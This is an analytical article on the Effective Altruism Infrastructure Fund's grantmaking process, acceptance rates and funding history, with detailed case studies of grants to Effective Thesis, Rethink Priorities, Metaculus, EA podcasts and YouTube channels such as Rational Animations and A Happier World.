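# Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund grants to research, media and shared services

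## What is the fund, and how does it choose projects?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its adherents give to charity, choose careers and do research with that aim, chiefly in global health, animal welfare and the reduction of risks to humanity's long-term future. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) gives donors' money to projects that support the movement as a whole. It is part of EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford-based charity that also runs conferences, courses and an online forum. The fund started around 2017 and was called the EA Meta Fund until 2020, when Jonas Vollmer, then the new head of EA Funds, announced the present name without changing the fund's scope.

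"Infrastructure" here means work that helps other altruistic projects by bringing them people, money or knowledge. Many people in the movement call it "meta" work. Examples include a podcast about which problems matter most, a service that helps students pick thesis topics, and an office shared by several charities. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, the fund's page on the EA Funds website, justifies paying for this work on the grounds that it can multiply the effect of people who do direct work, such as vaccinating children or freeing hens from cages. Suppose $20,000 spent on a fundraising website brings $100,000 to effective charities. The $20,000 has done five times as much as a direct gift would have if those donors would otherwise have given nothing, but it has done nothing if they would have given the same money anyway. The multiplier argument therefore depends entirely on a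 project's counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

On the same page, EA Funds gives reasons not to donate. A donor may disagree with the managers, doubt the argument for meta charity, or like only some meta charities, or may want the money to go directly towards helping others, "with as little ambiguity as possible". This last concern applies strongly to research and media grants, because many steps lie between a podcast episode and any benefit to a person or animal, and few of those steps leave a record.

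### From application to renewal

Since mid-2021 the fund has taken applications all year round. Managers first quickly reject applications that are out of scope or clearly below the funding bar, without evaluating them substantively. Barnes and Zhang (2023) call this a desk rejection in *June 2023*, one of the fund's payout reports, which describe the grants made in a period and sometimes give the managers' reasons.

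One manager then investigates each remaining application. Managers talk to referees, look at past work and sometimes make a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness. Michael Aird, a guest manager in 2021, made numerical forecasts for most of the grants he handled so that he could check his judgement later (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021, *May-August 2021*). In 2024, most managers worked only about five hours a week, according to Harri Besceli in *Brief updates on EAIF*.

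Decisions involve managers besides the investigator. Tom Barnes, as an assistant manager, did the primary investigation of several grants and wrote notes on them, and other managers made the final decisions. Managers do not vote on grants where they have a conflict of interest. Aird, for example, gathered information on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, but did not vote on its grant because he was working with Metaculus on a tournament. The fund can also grant part of a request. One anonymous applicant asked for more than $100,000 to set up an organisation that would remove operational bottlenecks for charities, and received $10,000 for legal fees and preparation to help the fund and the applicant judge the larger plan.

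Barnes's account of Causeway, an online platform for employees' charitable giving, illustrates the fund's reasoning. The fund gave Causeway $50,000 in mid-2022 to help it launch and another $50,000 in January 2023. People the managers consulted thought highly of the two founders. Barnes and his colleagues estimated that the charities in Causeway's portfolios were on average about as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. They concluded that the grant would succeed only if each dollar moved many more in donations. They also doubted that the platform could grow as fast as its founders hoped. Charity Navigator, a large American charity-rating organisation, later acquired Causeway. The acquisition was a respectable outcome for a start-up, but it doesn't show how much money reached better charities.

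The fund's managers recommend grants, and EA Funds pays them after checking the recipients. For June 2023 to March 2024, the managers recommended $1,697,882, of which EA Funds had paid $1,386,854, according to *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Some of the rest was still awaiting these checks, known as due diligence. The median applicant had an answer in 27 days, and the median turnaround for a paid grant was 57 days. Recipients can also return unspent money. A biosecurity researcher who received $15,500 for a career change went through three final-round work trials, decided to finish a PhD instead, and promised to return the unspent $5,500.

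Reporting is the weak part of the process. The managers shortened their payout reports in 2021, arguing that long ones took time away from grantmaking, and published no report on the 2022 grants until *June 2023*. EA Funds set up a public grants database instead, which lists the recipient, amount, purpose and date of each non-confidential grant but gives very little reasoning. Confidentiality also limits the public record. In the period to March 2024, eight grantees who together received $521,206, well over a third of the money paid, asked for anonymity in the public reports. As of mid-November 2026, the newest payout report on the fund's page covered grants only up to March 2024. Reviews of what past grants achieved are even rarer than payout reports.

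A grantee who wants more money applies again, and the managers can use the first grant as evidence. In this report, "recurring support" means two or more separate grants to the same organisation or project. It shows that managers were willing to pay again, but not that they had measured the results of the first grant.

### 80,000 Hours and the Open Philanthropy rule

In its early years, the fund gave much of its money in repeat grants to established organisations. The clearest example is 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and received five grants totalling $865,000 between November 2018 and July 2020. Daniel and colleagues expected the fund's 2021 grants to exceed $5 million and to equal 1.3 times its total for 2018 to 2020. That implies a total of roughly $3.8 million for those three years, more than a fifth of which went to 80,000 Hours.

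The arrangement was also rather close, since 80,000 Hours, CEA and EA Funds were all part of one legal body, later called Effective Ventures. EA Funds responded to this worry on a help page, *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, saying that the fund's managers were independent and that its sister projects applied through the normal public procedure.

The fund ran short of money in 2021. Its grantmaking was on course to reach more than 2.7 times the 2020 level, while donations from January to November fell to $1.4 million, from $1.7 million in the same months of 2020. The managers sought support from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $500,000 in 2021 and gave further support in February 2022. It later recommended another $4,929,000 for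 the fund to grant to others.

This created a problem of double funding. If Open Philanthropy had decided how much an organisation should get, and the fund then added to it out of Open Philanthropy's money, the organisation would end up with more than anyone had deliberately chosen to give it, and two sets of staff would have assessed the same budget. Daniel and colleagues therefore tentatively decided that, by default, the fund would not support organisations that were Open Philanthropy grantees and planned to ask it for renewed funding. They acknowledged the counterargument that a large organisation would ideally have several funders, each paying its fair share. They also allowed exceptions, such as for urgent opportunities that needed a small or medium-sized grant, or for work outside the purpose of the Open Philanthropy grant. Individuals with Open Philanthropy money remained eligible.

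The default made a repeat of the 80,000 Hours pattern less likely, because Open Philanthropy funded most of the biggest meta organisations. That left the fund with newer and smaller applicants, which had less of a track record and usually needed each grant more.

### How many applicants succeed

The share of applications that the fund approved fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024.

| Period | Acceptance rate, leaving out desk rejections | Acceptance rate, counting them | Grants approved | Sum approved | Source |
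|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2021 | 71% | not published | 42 | $1.7M | Daniel and colleagues |
| 2022 | 51% | 44% | 264 | $11.3M | Barnes and Zhang |
| January–early June 2023 | 43% | 34% | 83 | $2.1M | Barnes and Zhang |
| Mid-June 2023–March 2024 | 28.3% | 18.4% | 49 | $1.7M | Zhang and colleagues |

These rates do not all measure the same thing. The 71% leaves out withdrawn applications as well as desk rejections. The early 2023 rates leave out 34 applications still under evaluation. The 44% and 34% come from dividing the counts that Barnes and Zhang published. The $2,079,927 total at the top of their report covers only 2023, although the report deals with grants from January 2022 onwards. With 2022 included, the managers recommended about $13.3 million.

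The 71% was also a peak. In the round just before it, according to *The EA Infrastructure Fund also has $1.2–$4 million in room for more*, the managers desk-rejected 21 of 79 applications and funded 25 of the other 58, or 43%. Daniel and colleagues thought 71% looked high. They reviewed their decisions and asked Vollmer for a spot check, and he found very few grants that seemed perhaps below the bar. They thought the fund lacked good projects and founders more than it lacked managers' time to vet them, so a high rate was tolerable as long as the projects were good.

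The fund's acceptance rate can fall without its managers becoming stricter. Applicants requested $77.8 million in 2022, an average of about $131,000 each, and $17.1 million in early 2023, an average of about $61,000 each. The fund approved a similar share of the money requested in each period, 14% in 2022 and 12% in early 2023, with some decisions still pending. The later drop in the acceptance rate is harder to explain without stricter selection, because desk rejections rose from 13% of applications in 2022 to 35% in the period to March 2024, and the acceptance rate among the remaining applications also fell.

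### Less money, and a narrower purpose

FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. In 2023, Barnes and Zhang warned that if donations continued at their post-FTX rate, the fund would have to forgo about $3.5 million in grants it considered worth making over six months.

At about the same time, the fund and Open Philanthropy, its largest backer, began to separate so that the movement would have more funders independent of each other. Open Philanthropy's employees gave up their leadership positions at the fund, including Max Daniel, who had chaired it. To soften the break, Open Philanthropy added two dollars to every dollar that others gave, up to $3.5 million, until the end of January 2024. By Zhang and colleagues' count, individuals gave about $1.2 million in the months after August 2023 and the match brought the total to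 $3.2 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly two-thirds of the new money.

Individual donors have less time than a foundation to study a fund, and Parikh and Zhang (2023) argued that EAIF had become too hard to judge. It had made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million since the start of 2020, for purposes ranging from local EA groups to AI safety retreats and early-stage global health projects. Managers had to decide, for example, how much a career in present-day poverty relief is worth compared with one aimed at the far future. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, admitted that the fund's "bottom line" had been unclear even to him.

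Parikh and Zhang described a strategy for the fund that they called "principles-first". The fund would favour research that helps people choose between causes, communities built around impartial and ambitious altruism in general, and tools that help people reason well. It would not fund an introductory website on AI safety, an animal welfare group, or a group that raises money only for global health charities. Among the hypothetical applications they sorted, those in scope included a podcast with new thinking from several cause areas and a $500,000 budget for an organisation doing research on cause prioritisation.

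One reader objected that the proposal would leave global health projects without an EA Fund to apply to. Groups working on AI or animals could apply to other EA Funds, but the Global Health and Development Fund was not taking applications. Linch Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem and doubted that donors or suitable grantmakers could be found for such work. The strategy was meant to make the fund easier to assess, but it may have made individual grants harder to assess. In a later comment on a grant for public philosophy, Zhang wrote that the benefits of principles-first work are diffuse, so managers and donors may struggle to tell whether a grant did any good.

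### From 2024 to the search for a new head

The fund made 40 grants in 2024, totalling $1.4 million. According to *Marginal Funding at EAIF*, a fundraising post from November 2025 (Besceli, 2025), 18% went to research, 11% to EA-related content, 26% to EA groups and 29% to other services and infrastructure, such as shared offices and support programmes. Fundraising for effective charities still received 9% and community building for particular causes or careers 6%, so the new strategy had shifted the fund's priorities without excluding those categories.

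By the time of that post, the fund had made 34 grants in 2025, worth $2.4 million. The average grant had roughly doubled, from about $36,000 to $71,000, while the split between areas had stayed much the same. Besceli expected the fund to grant $2.8 million by the end of the year and have $0.9 million left. It needed another $1.9 million to grant the same amount in 2026.

EA Funds merged back into CEA, where it began, on 1 July 2025. Loïc Watine, director of EA Funds since January 2026, wrote in a post for EA Funds that CEA runs programmes itself, while EAIF pays for independent research, new organisations and other work that CEA is not best placed to do. Watine conceded that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that fundraising had been too limited, which he attributed largely to the lack of full-time leaders. His model was the Animal Welfare Fund, which went from raising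 roughly $3 million a year to $10 million after it got a full-time leader.

CEA therefore advertised for a full-time head of EAIF in spring 2026. The new head would also take over CEA's Community Building Grants, a programme for established national and city groups. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026) says that the programme's money will stay separate from the fund's. The job advertisement, Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, left the new head to decide which grants to prioritise and how the fund should stand in relation to other funders. It also claimed, without giving evidence, that cause prioritisation research, communication about EA principles and small early-stage projects would often go without support if EAIF did not exist. The first deadline moved from 22 April to 3 May, and in the summer *The Effective Altruism Opportunities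 Board* listed the post as open again, with a deadline of 11 August. No appointment, new strategy or grant total for 2026 has come to light since then.

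## What became of Effective Thesis and the research organisations?

In 2020 the fund gave Effective Thesis, which helps university students choose research topics, a grant to shrink or find other funders, followed in 2021 by a grant to expand. Effective Thesis later published a calculation of what a year of its work had achieved, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat it.

### How a thesis might steer a career

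The service is mainly for students who would probably become researchers anyway. In its impact report for June 2021 to June 2022, Effective Thesis said it tries to change what these students work on, mostly inside universities, which have far more research posts than EA organisations. Many students choose a PhD topic that grows out of their master's thesis, and the PhD topic then shapes the rest of their career. Advice when they are choosing a topic could therefore redirect years of work. As evidence, Effective Thesis cited a 2017 paper by Jia, Wang and Szymanski, which suggests that researchers tend to stay close to their first topic.

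That finding supports the service only if researchers stay with a topic because they have built up skills and contacts in it, since a coach's early influence would then last. If they stay because the topic reflected a settled interest, a student whom a coach had talked into another subject could drift back.

The managers originally argued that the advice took little of researchers' time. An experienced researcher spent one to three hours on each student, who then spent about 300 hours on the thesis, according to the EA Meta Fund's *July 2019* (2019). Effective Thesis had 44 coaches, who could have taken on at least twice as many students. Since September 2018, it had coached 60 of more than 200 applicants. The fund gave it $10,000, mainly to learn whether the idea worked.

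### An exit grant, then twelve times as much

The next grant, of $20,000, came outside the normal rounds in 2020. The fund managers still liked the idea but had come to think that volunteers might run the project better than a single full-time manager. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Off-Cycle Grants 2020* (2020) calls the money an exit grant. The grant gave David Janků, the project manager, six months to hand the work to volunteers or look for other funders.

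By mid-2021 the fund had different managers, who approved $239,200 for Effective Thesis to cover a year of costs and expansion. Daniel and colleagues reported that Michael Aird, who investigated the application, considered the service's work and impact so far "decent but not amazing". He thought the need was real, the plans were pretty good and the record was reasonable for a project that had run on so little money. Any further support would depend on what Effective Thesis did with this grant.

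Effective Thesis grew to the equivalent of about three full-time employees, who added databases of supervisors and funding, a newsletter of research openings and an online community to the coaching. Applications for coaching rose from 174 to 294 in a year. Effective Thesis spent about $160,000 between July 2021 and July 2022, including $143,367 on salaries. The total was about $79,000 less than the fund had approved for a year, partly because the service began the period on a tight budget with low pay.

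The fund made another grant in October 2022. The payout report for that period highlighted only grants from 2023, so it gives no reasons for this one.

### From 9 cases to 135

Effective Thesis expected most of its impact to come from a few people, so it counted "high-impact cases" in its 2022 evaluation. Staff nominated these and compared them with the previous year's list to keep the standard consistent. Short-term cases were students whom the service had recently helped in an important way, while long-term cases often involved an effect on someone's career a year or more later.

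The survey went to 549 people, and 97 (about 18%) replied. Among students who had applied during the year, Effective Thesis knew of nine short-term cases. It multiplied this by five because only about a fifth of users had replied, and then by three because only a third of the students had reached their thesis deadline, when the service asks for feedback. This gave an estimate of 135 cases.

To estimate how many of its 135 short-term cases would last, Effective Thesis looked at 36 older cases and found that 19 of them (53%) had become long-term. At that rate, about 71 of the 135 would do the same. Dividing $160,000 by 135 and by 71 gave about $1,200 per short-term case and $2,250 per long-term case.

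Two corrections change these results only slightly. The first is for rounding, some of which was generous. Effective Thesis used a response rate of 21.6%, adjusted because more engaged users were more likely to reply. With that rate and the exact share of finished theses, the estimate is 126 cases. The second is for five of the 36 older cases, which the service discovered only because they had already become long-term successes. Of the 31 it had recorded beforehand, 15 lasted, or 48%.

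The multiplication by five matters far more. It assumes that the people who ignored the survey had benefited as often as those who answered it, but a student whose career has just changed course is surely more likely to respond. Effective Thesis acknowledged that 135 was "perhaps still a bit inflated" but did not say by how much. The table shows how widely the estimate can vary.

| Assumption | Short-term cases | Cost of each | Long-term cases at 53% | Cost of each |
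|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-respondents benefited as often as respondents | 135 | $1,200 | 71 | $2,250 |
| Non-respondents had no such cases | 27 | $5,900 | 14 | $11,200 |
| Only the nine observed cases count | 9 | $17,800 | 5 | $33,700 |

The last row is too pessimistic, since most of the year's students had not finished their theses, and some of them must have benefited too. The true figure is probably between those in the first two rows, which differ by a factor of five. Effective Thesis nevertheless called its own cost figures an upper bound, because some people use the website without ever getting in touch. Karolina Sarek, for example, found a charity through the site and later co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. Nobody knows whether there are enough such people to outweigh the bias in the survey.

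Even $17,800 would be a good price for several years of better research. Whether the service delivered that depends on what its students would have done otherwise, but the evaluation had no comparison group and relied on students' own guesses. One mathematics student, already interested in AI alignment, rated the career advice ten out of ten and put the chance of not getting such help elsewhere at 80%. About two-thirds of coaching applicants were already considerably engaged with EA, so they had other places to find a good topic. Effective Thesis conceded that it seemed to be acting as "an internal service for the EA community".

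Another published case, that of Koen Schoenmakers, shows how hard the judgement is. He found a research agenda on the website and wrote his undergraduate philosophy thesis on a topic from it. Through the site he also learned of a Stanford laboratory, where he later worked on biosecurity. He then accepted a place on a moral psychology PhD at Harvard. He thought the Stanford position had helped him get into Harvard, so the service may well have advanced his career, but it didn't determine his subject. He also pointed out that he could not know which candidate he had beaten to the Stanford post.

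The survey raised a more basic doubt about the theory, because coached students valued the service more for new contacts and career advice than for help choosing or refining a topic. This surprised Effective Thesis. Still, eight of the 15 new cases in the report involved a change of research direction or help finding a topic. The supervisor database did worse. Of the 25 users who answered, two had found a supervisor or mentor through it. Aird, whose recommendation had depended on the service's future progress, was among those who commented on the report.

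### From advice to ready-made projects

Effective Thesis wanted $316,200 a year to continue on its 2022 path, about twice what it had just spent. Joel, its director from July 2023 to August 2024, later publicly appealed for donations to it. He counted more than 500 students who had received individual guidance and at least 200 theses that the service had influenced. He gave no method for the second number, which seems low beside the earlier estimate. If one year's work produced 135 high-impact cases, the total number of influenced theses, most of them presumably lower-impact, should by then have been well above 200. "At least" allows for that, but his number fits the lower rows of the table better.

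In 2025 Effective Thesis changed its method, announcing a four-week fellowship for students still comparing topics and a three-month one for students ready to begin. In the longer programme, a student picks a project the service has already vetted and develops it into a thesis with a mentor. The mentors for AI projects came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Institute for Progress and Uppsala University. Two young charities offered projects on violence prevention in East Africa and Colombia. This design removes some of the guesswork, because a charity that proposed a question can report whether the answer was useful. Coefficient Giving has also supported the service. The programme for autumn 2026 was an accelerator.

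### Rethink Priorities: from $10,000 to $248,300

Rethink Priorities studies which problems and interventions most deserve money. In early 2019 it was a project of another charity, Rethink Charity, and was $120,000 short of its budget for the year. The EA Meta Fund's managers gave it $10,000. They had not reviewed all of its research in detail, and the fund's *March 2019* (2019) describes their impression of what they had reviewed as "neutral-to-positive". They reasoned that even if few people read the reports, the work would train researchers whom donors might need later.

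The managers then gave Rethink Priorities $12,000 that summer. Researchers at other institutions had suggested two projects, one on climate change and mass migration and the other on the cost-effectiveness of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The managers took this interest as a sign that the work would be useful, but let Rethink Priorities spend the money as it liked. In the same round they gave $20,000 for the EA Survey, an annual questionnaire about the movement's members. Rethink Charity received $15,000 to run it, and CEA received $5,000 to buy extra analysis from Rethink.

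The EA Infrastructure Fund's *March 2020* (2020) records that the sum then jumped to $105,000. Ding, Foster and colleagues (2020) explained that Rethink Priorities was becoming independent of its parent and needed money for core costs, including more staff and health benefits. They thought its research could have practical implications for choosing between causes in future, but did not name a decision that it had already changed.

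In 2021 the fund approved $248,300 for Rethink Priorities. About half paid for nine research interns, equivalent to seven full-time posts, and the rest for research on the EA movement itself. Michelle Hutchinson, the manager responsible, explained the grant in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021). Few people could teach this kind of research, and at least one person who started at Rethink Priorities had gone on to do well. Luisa Rodriguez had become a research assistant on William MacAskill's book about the long-term future and was about to join 80,000 Hours. She thought she would probably not have become a full-time EA researcher without that start. Hutchinson's main worry was that few of the staff had long experience of such research. No information has come to light about what the nine interns did next.

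The managers disagreed about the other half. Some thought that organisations such as CEA should commission the surveys, since people are more likely to act on research they have asked for. Hutchinson estimated that respondents spend a total of 25 working weeks, or about 1,000 hours, filling in each EA Survey, so an unread survey would waste their time as well as the fund's money. The managers approved the grant anyway, because local groups with little money of their own might also use the results.

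They came back to this disagreement two years later. Rethink Priorities asked for $29,600 to survey the movement's mood after FTX collapsed, including trust in its leaders and concerns about harassment. The fund offered $15,000 and hoped that organisations with their own questions would pay the rest. It also gave $9,000 for a survey of which skills EA organisations lacked. University groups and others had welcomed the proposal, though the managers feared that inexperienced organisers would take the results too literally and recruit only for the listed skills.

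A smaller grant better illustrates the gap between doing research and getting it used. In December 2023 the fund awarded Rethink Priorities $10,000 for staff time to publish a backlog of finished reports, according to the grant table that fund manager Linch Zhang posted with the payout report (Linch, 2024).

### The cross-cause model

The largest research grant in that payout report was $168,000 for Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model. Rethink Priorities (2023) had released a first version in November 2023. A user enters assumptions about a project in global health, animal welfare or the prevention of human extinction, and the software estimates the project's effect on the total welfare of everyone affected. In principle, a donor can then compare a malaria programme with a campaign for hen welfare. The grant was to improve the model and add a "portfolio builder" to help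 donors divide a budget between causes.

The managers admired the model's ambition. Nobody in the movement had published one of comparable breadth in more than a decade. But some of them found its default values "insufficiently principled or overly conservative", as Zhang and colleagues put it. A user with no view on how an animal's suffering compares with a person's will leave the default in place, so the answer will depend on the researchers' judgement. To renew the grant, the managers wanted a method they could easily endorse, useful plans for improvement and some prospect of influencing major funders. They thought the grant was unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did.

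EA Funds probably paid the $168,000 grant, though this is hard to confirm. Zhang and colleagues marked it as approved but unpaid, pending due diligence. However, their breakdown by type of grant, whose stated total is the amount paid, includes six research grants worth $216,535. The research grants in the report and in Linch's table add up to that figure only if the $168,000 is included. Besceli later put research grants for 2024 at $249,811, which is large enough to include it, and EA Funds now lists a tool for cross-cause giving among the fund's results. EA Funds' public *Grants Database* can't settle the matter because it lists grants that managers recommended.

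Rethink Priorities delivered the tools, presenting test versions of two in *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence*. The original model could rank projects, but a donor can't work out how to split a budget from a ranking alone. The first tool, a portfolio builder, therefore accounts for how quickly extra money becomes less effective in each area and how much risk the donor will accept. The second, a "moral parliament", lets a donor weigh several ethical views when dividing the budget.

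In May 2026 Rethink Priorities used these tools itself when it launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animals and global catastrophic risks. It said that the portfolio builder and the moral parliament were part of the basis for the new fund and for Donor Compass, a quiz that suggests a personal allocation. The model behind the fund and the quiz now scores each fund over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, then combines the results from several moral outlooks. Donors can inspect and change the inputs, which partly addresses the managers' complaint about defaults. However, the managers had bet on large grantmakers changing their decisions, and there is no public example of one doing so because of the model.

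By then Rethink Priorities had outgrown the fund, with a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026, according to its fundraising post. Other funders were paying for similar work. Open Philanthropy recommended $88,240 in April 2024 for experiments on how the public responds to different ways of branding EA, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*. The eight EAIF grants to Rethink Priorities described here, excluding the 2019 EA Survey money, total $577,300. The early grants probably made more difference to its survival than the later ones, because it had little other funding at the time.

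The fund and Rethink Priorities also shared people. Linch Zhang worked for Rethink Priorities when the fund approved the model and the two surveys, but Zhang and colleagues state that he had no part in those decisions. He then left to work full-time for EA Funds. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, helped write the fund's June 2023 payout report, and the fund's page lists him as an adviser. Neither document explains how the fund handles his connection when Rethink Priorities applies. Money may now also flow the other way, since the Cross-Cause Fund's model includes the Animal Welfare Fund, EAIF's sister fund, as a possible recipient of donations.

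### Metaculus and the Effective Institutions Project

In 2021 Metaculus, the forecasting platform, received $308,043 in two grants about two months apart. The first, of $234,543, was for staff to run about ten forecasting tournaments on subjects such as biosecurity and animal welfare, improve the site's tools and publish an annual survey of its impact. The second, of $73,500, paid for a full-time writer of EA-related questions and included $20,000 towards prizes. Metaculus had already run tournaments with organisations including Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, so the fund's managers had past work to judge it by.

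The Effective Institutions Project asked for $70,000 and received $20,417. It grew out of a volunteer group that wanted to improve how governments and other powerful bodies make decisions. The grant paid for three to four months of part-time work by Ian David Moss, one of its leaders, on a framework for identifying the institutions most worth improving. Max Daniel, who wrote up the grant, explained that the group had attracted many members but had produced little he could judge. He also worried that an early, mediocre effort might discourage better people from entering the field.

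Daniel's deeper objection was that making an institution more competent does not always make the world better. He doubted that anyone could say, for example, whether it would be good or bad overall if the US Department of Defense became better at forecasting AI progress. He preferred specialists in particular policy areas to a general programme. But he was also unsure of his own judgement, and a small grant gave the group a chance to prove him wrong.

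Moss completed the framework, and the fund then gave $25,000 for five months' work on a list of key institutions. The two grants together came to about two-thirds of the original request, and the managers saw the finished framework before they funded the list. The payout reports for 2022 to March 2024 discuss neither Moss's organisation nor Metaculus, so the fund's published account ends with Moss's finished framework and Metaculus's plans.

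## Which podcasts, videos, books and translations lasted?

The fund's managers often wanted to see some work from new podcasters and film-makers before they paid for more, as they did with the Effective Institutions Project. Most media grants were small and went to one or two people who had made little before. One of those grants funded a project that became a YouTube channel with hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and three of the books came out. Many of the other projects left little public record after the grant.

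### How a video might change a career

Funders of media grants hope that many people will come across a podcast or video, some will look for more, and a few will eventually change their careers or their giving. Buck Shlegeris, one of the managers, described this process in a report on the early 2021 grants by the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021). His example was Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some viewers first hear of the subject from Miles. Others have already heard five hours of such material, and Shlegeris suspected that a sixth was pretty helpful in drawing them further in. People already involved use the videos to keep up with research.

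In the 2020 EA Survey, 23% of respondents named books as important to their involvement. Shlegeris said that someone who finishes a book has spent far longer with the ideas than someone who watches a video. But the survey reached only people who had joined the movement, so it can't show how many readers never got involved. The cost of a new member depends on that number too.

Most new channels fail, so managers paid for early work partly to learn whether the creator was any good. A few thousand dollars buys a video or two, which managers can watch before deciding on a larger sum. In 2021 Rachel Shu received $5,000 for a short documentary about microCOVID, a project that helped people reduce their risk of catching COVID-19. About a month later she and Larissa Schiavo proposed six films for $80,000. Michael Aird saw large potential benefits, large potential harms and a substantial chance of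 little effect, so the fund gave $25,000 for initial work. A few years later it used the same reasoning to give Astra Kamratowski $7,716 for two animated videos. Based on a rough model, the managers were fairly pessimistic about whether the videos would justify their cost, but they wanted to find out whether they were wrong.

Luca Parodi, who had already run an Instagram account about rationality and EA, received $20,000 to make Italian-language material. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) listed the grant among their highlights in *September-December 2021*, but acknowledged that they had not reviewed what Parodi had made since.

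### Hear This Idea and three smaller podcasts

Hear This Idea is the clearest case of recurring support for a podcast. Its hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, interview researchers about new thinking in effective altruism. In 2021 the fund gave them $38,200 to run it part-time for a year, hire an editor and try out advertising, according to Daniel and colleagues. Further grants of $35,328 in 2023 and $6,197 in 2024 brought the total to $79,725.

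Max Daniel led the investigation of the 2023 grant and, in arguing for it, described the podcast's audience in unusual detail. The audience was modest but had doubled in a year. About a third of the listeners were students, and the vast majority did not work full-time on EA topics, so many could still change direction. The hosts planned episodes on building skills, more explicit suggestions for what listeners should do next, and a short series on AI risk. Part of the grant paid for help with Amplify, the podcast's own small grants programme, which was supporting 12 other media projects.

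The main argument against renewal was that the 80,000 Hours podcast covers similar ground for many of the same people. Barnes and Zhang record Daniel's estimate that more than a quarter of Hear This Idea's listeners did not follow that podcast, so nearly three-quarters may have. For those who did, the grant paid for more hours of a kind of conversation they already had, which may still be worth something if Shlegeris was right about the sixth hour. None of the figures covered career changes among listeners.

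EA Funds now lists the 2024 grant under "Featured grants with outstanding outcomes" but doesn't say what the outcomes were. The grant is the latest sign of activity in the fund's records, which don't show whether the podcast still releases episodes.

The Utilitarian podcast received more in one grant than Hear This Idea did in any of its three. Gus Docker got $54,000 in late 2021 for his work on the show and some equipment. His long interviews covered science and philosophy from the standpoint of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Chi Nguyen, a guest manager, acknowledged that utilitarianism is not the same as effective altruism but thought the topics overlapped. Her published explanation includes no audience figures or test for renewal. Docker later became the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which deals with the risks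 of powerful technologies. That podcast has a different funder and focus, so if the grant helped him get the job, it did so by training him as a presenter.

Aaron Maiwald and Lia Rodehorst, who had worked in podcasting and science journalism, received $1,787 for the production expenses of a German-language podcast. Sarah Emminghaus received $18,180 for the first six episodes of a German-language interview show, or about $3,000 an episode, most of it for her own salary. Because the smaller grant did not pay for its makers' time, the grant amounts are a poor guide to what each podcast really cost to make. Shlegeris said that before renewing Maiwald's grant he would ask German speakers whether the episodes were good. The payout reports list no renewal or audience figures for either podcast.

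### Two YouTube channels from the same round

In early 2021 Shlegeris recommended $30,000 for Rational Animations and $24,000 for A Happier World, for nearly the same reasons. A Happier World had the more promising start. Its creator, Jeroen Willems, had just finished a master's degree in television directing, and Shlegeris was very impressed by his student video about pandemics. Rational Animations was a new channel run by two members of the movement. Shlegeris thought its videos were "nowhere near as well-made" as Miles's and that it would most likely never produce much strong content. But its creators understood EA ideas, wanted feedback and might get advice from someone who knew how to succeed on YouTube. Even if the channel failed, they would have learned to make videos.

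Rational Animations had 351,000 subscribers by April 2025, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). It described itself as an international team of about 40 people focused particularly on AI safety. A more recent but undated profile, OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, lists 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 videos. Short clips account for 27% of the views.

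Other funders paid for nearly all of this growth. By September 2025 the channel had received $4,395,132 in grants, including at least $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from FTX's charitable fund. EAIF's $30,000 is less than 1% of the total. It came early, when a small sum could have mattered most, but nobody has shown that the creators would have given up without it. The channel is popular but not self-supporting, since OutlierKit estimates its revenue at only $70 to $228 a month. EAIF might not fund it today, because the principles-first strategy moved the fund away from introductory material on AI safety.

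In late 2021 the fund gave A Happier World $65,500 more, to top up Willems's first grant and pay him for another 12 months. The managers said that he had made high-quality videos and that the EA community had received some of them very well. This is fair evidence of his skill, but it does little to show that he was reaching new people.

By early 2024 Willems had made 14 long videos, including the student one, and 26 short ones. He reported in his fundraising appeal, *A Happier World YouTube channel promoting EA ideas*, that each long video had drawn between 1,000 and 13,000 views. The channel gained about 30,000 views in 2022 and 40,000 in 2023, while average viewing time rose from 2 minutes 19 seconds to 3 minutes 35 seconds. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire the movement, shared two of the videos. Several of Willems's friends from outside EA gave to effective charities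 after watching, and hundreds of viewers clicked links to charities, though he did not know how much they gave.

Willems also said that he sometimes bought advertisements, which inflated the view counts. By his figures, people would have watched for about 2,400 hours in 2023 if every view had lasted the average time. But his channel had only about 300 of the 3,000 yearly hours that YouTube requires before a channel can earn money from viewers. YouTube doesn't count viewing from advertisements or its feed of short clips toward that requirement, so those two sources probably supplied most of the viewing.

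The fund refused a renewal in March 2024 and gave no feedback. Willems guessed that the reasons were his slow output, the uncertain odds of success and the fund's higher bar, and he conceded that the channel had probably not been very cost-effective so far. He then asked the public for $55,000 through Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, and raised $2,790. That paid for about a month's work on a video about testing sewage for signs of the next pandemic. In mid-2024 he shared an unfinished version, paused fundraising indefinitely and started looking for a job. His profile on a mirror of the EA Forum still lists him as a YouTuber at A Happier World but shows no sign of new videos.

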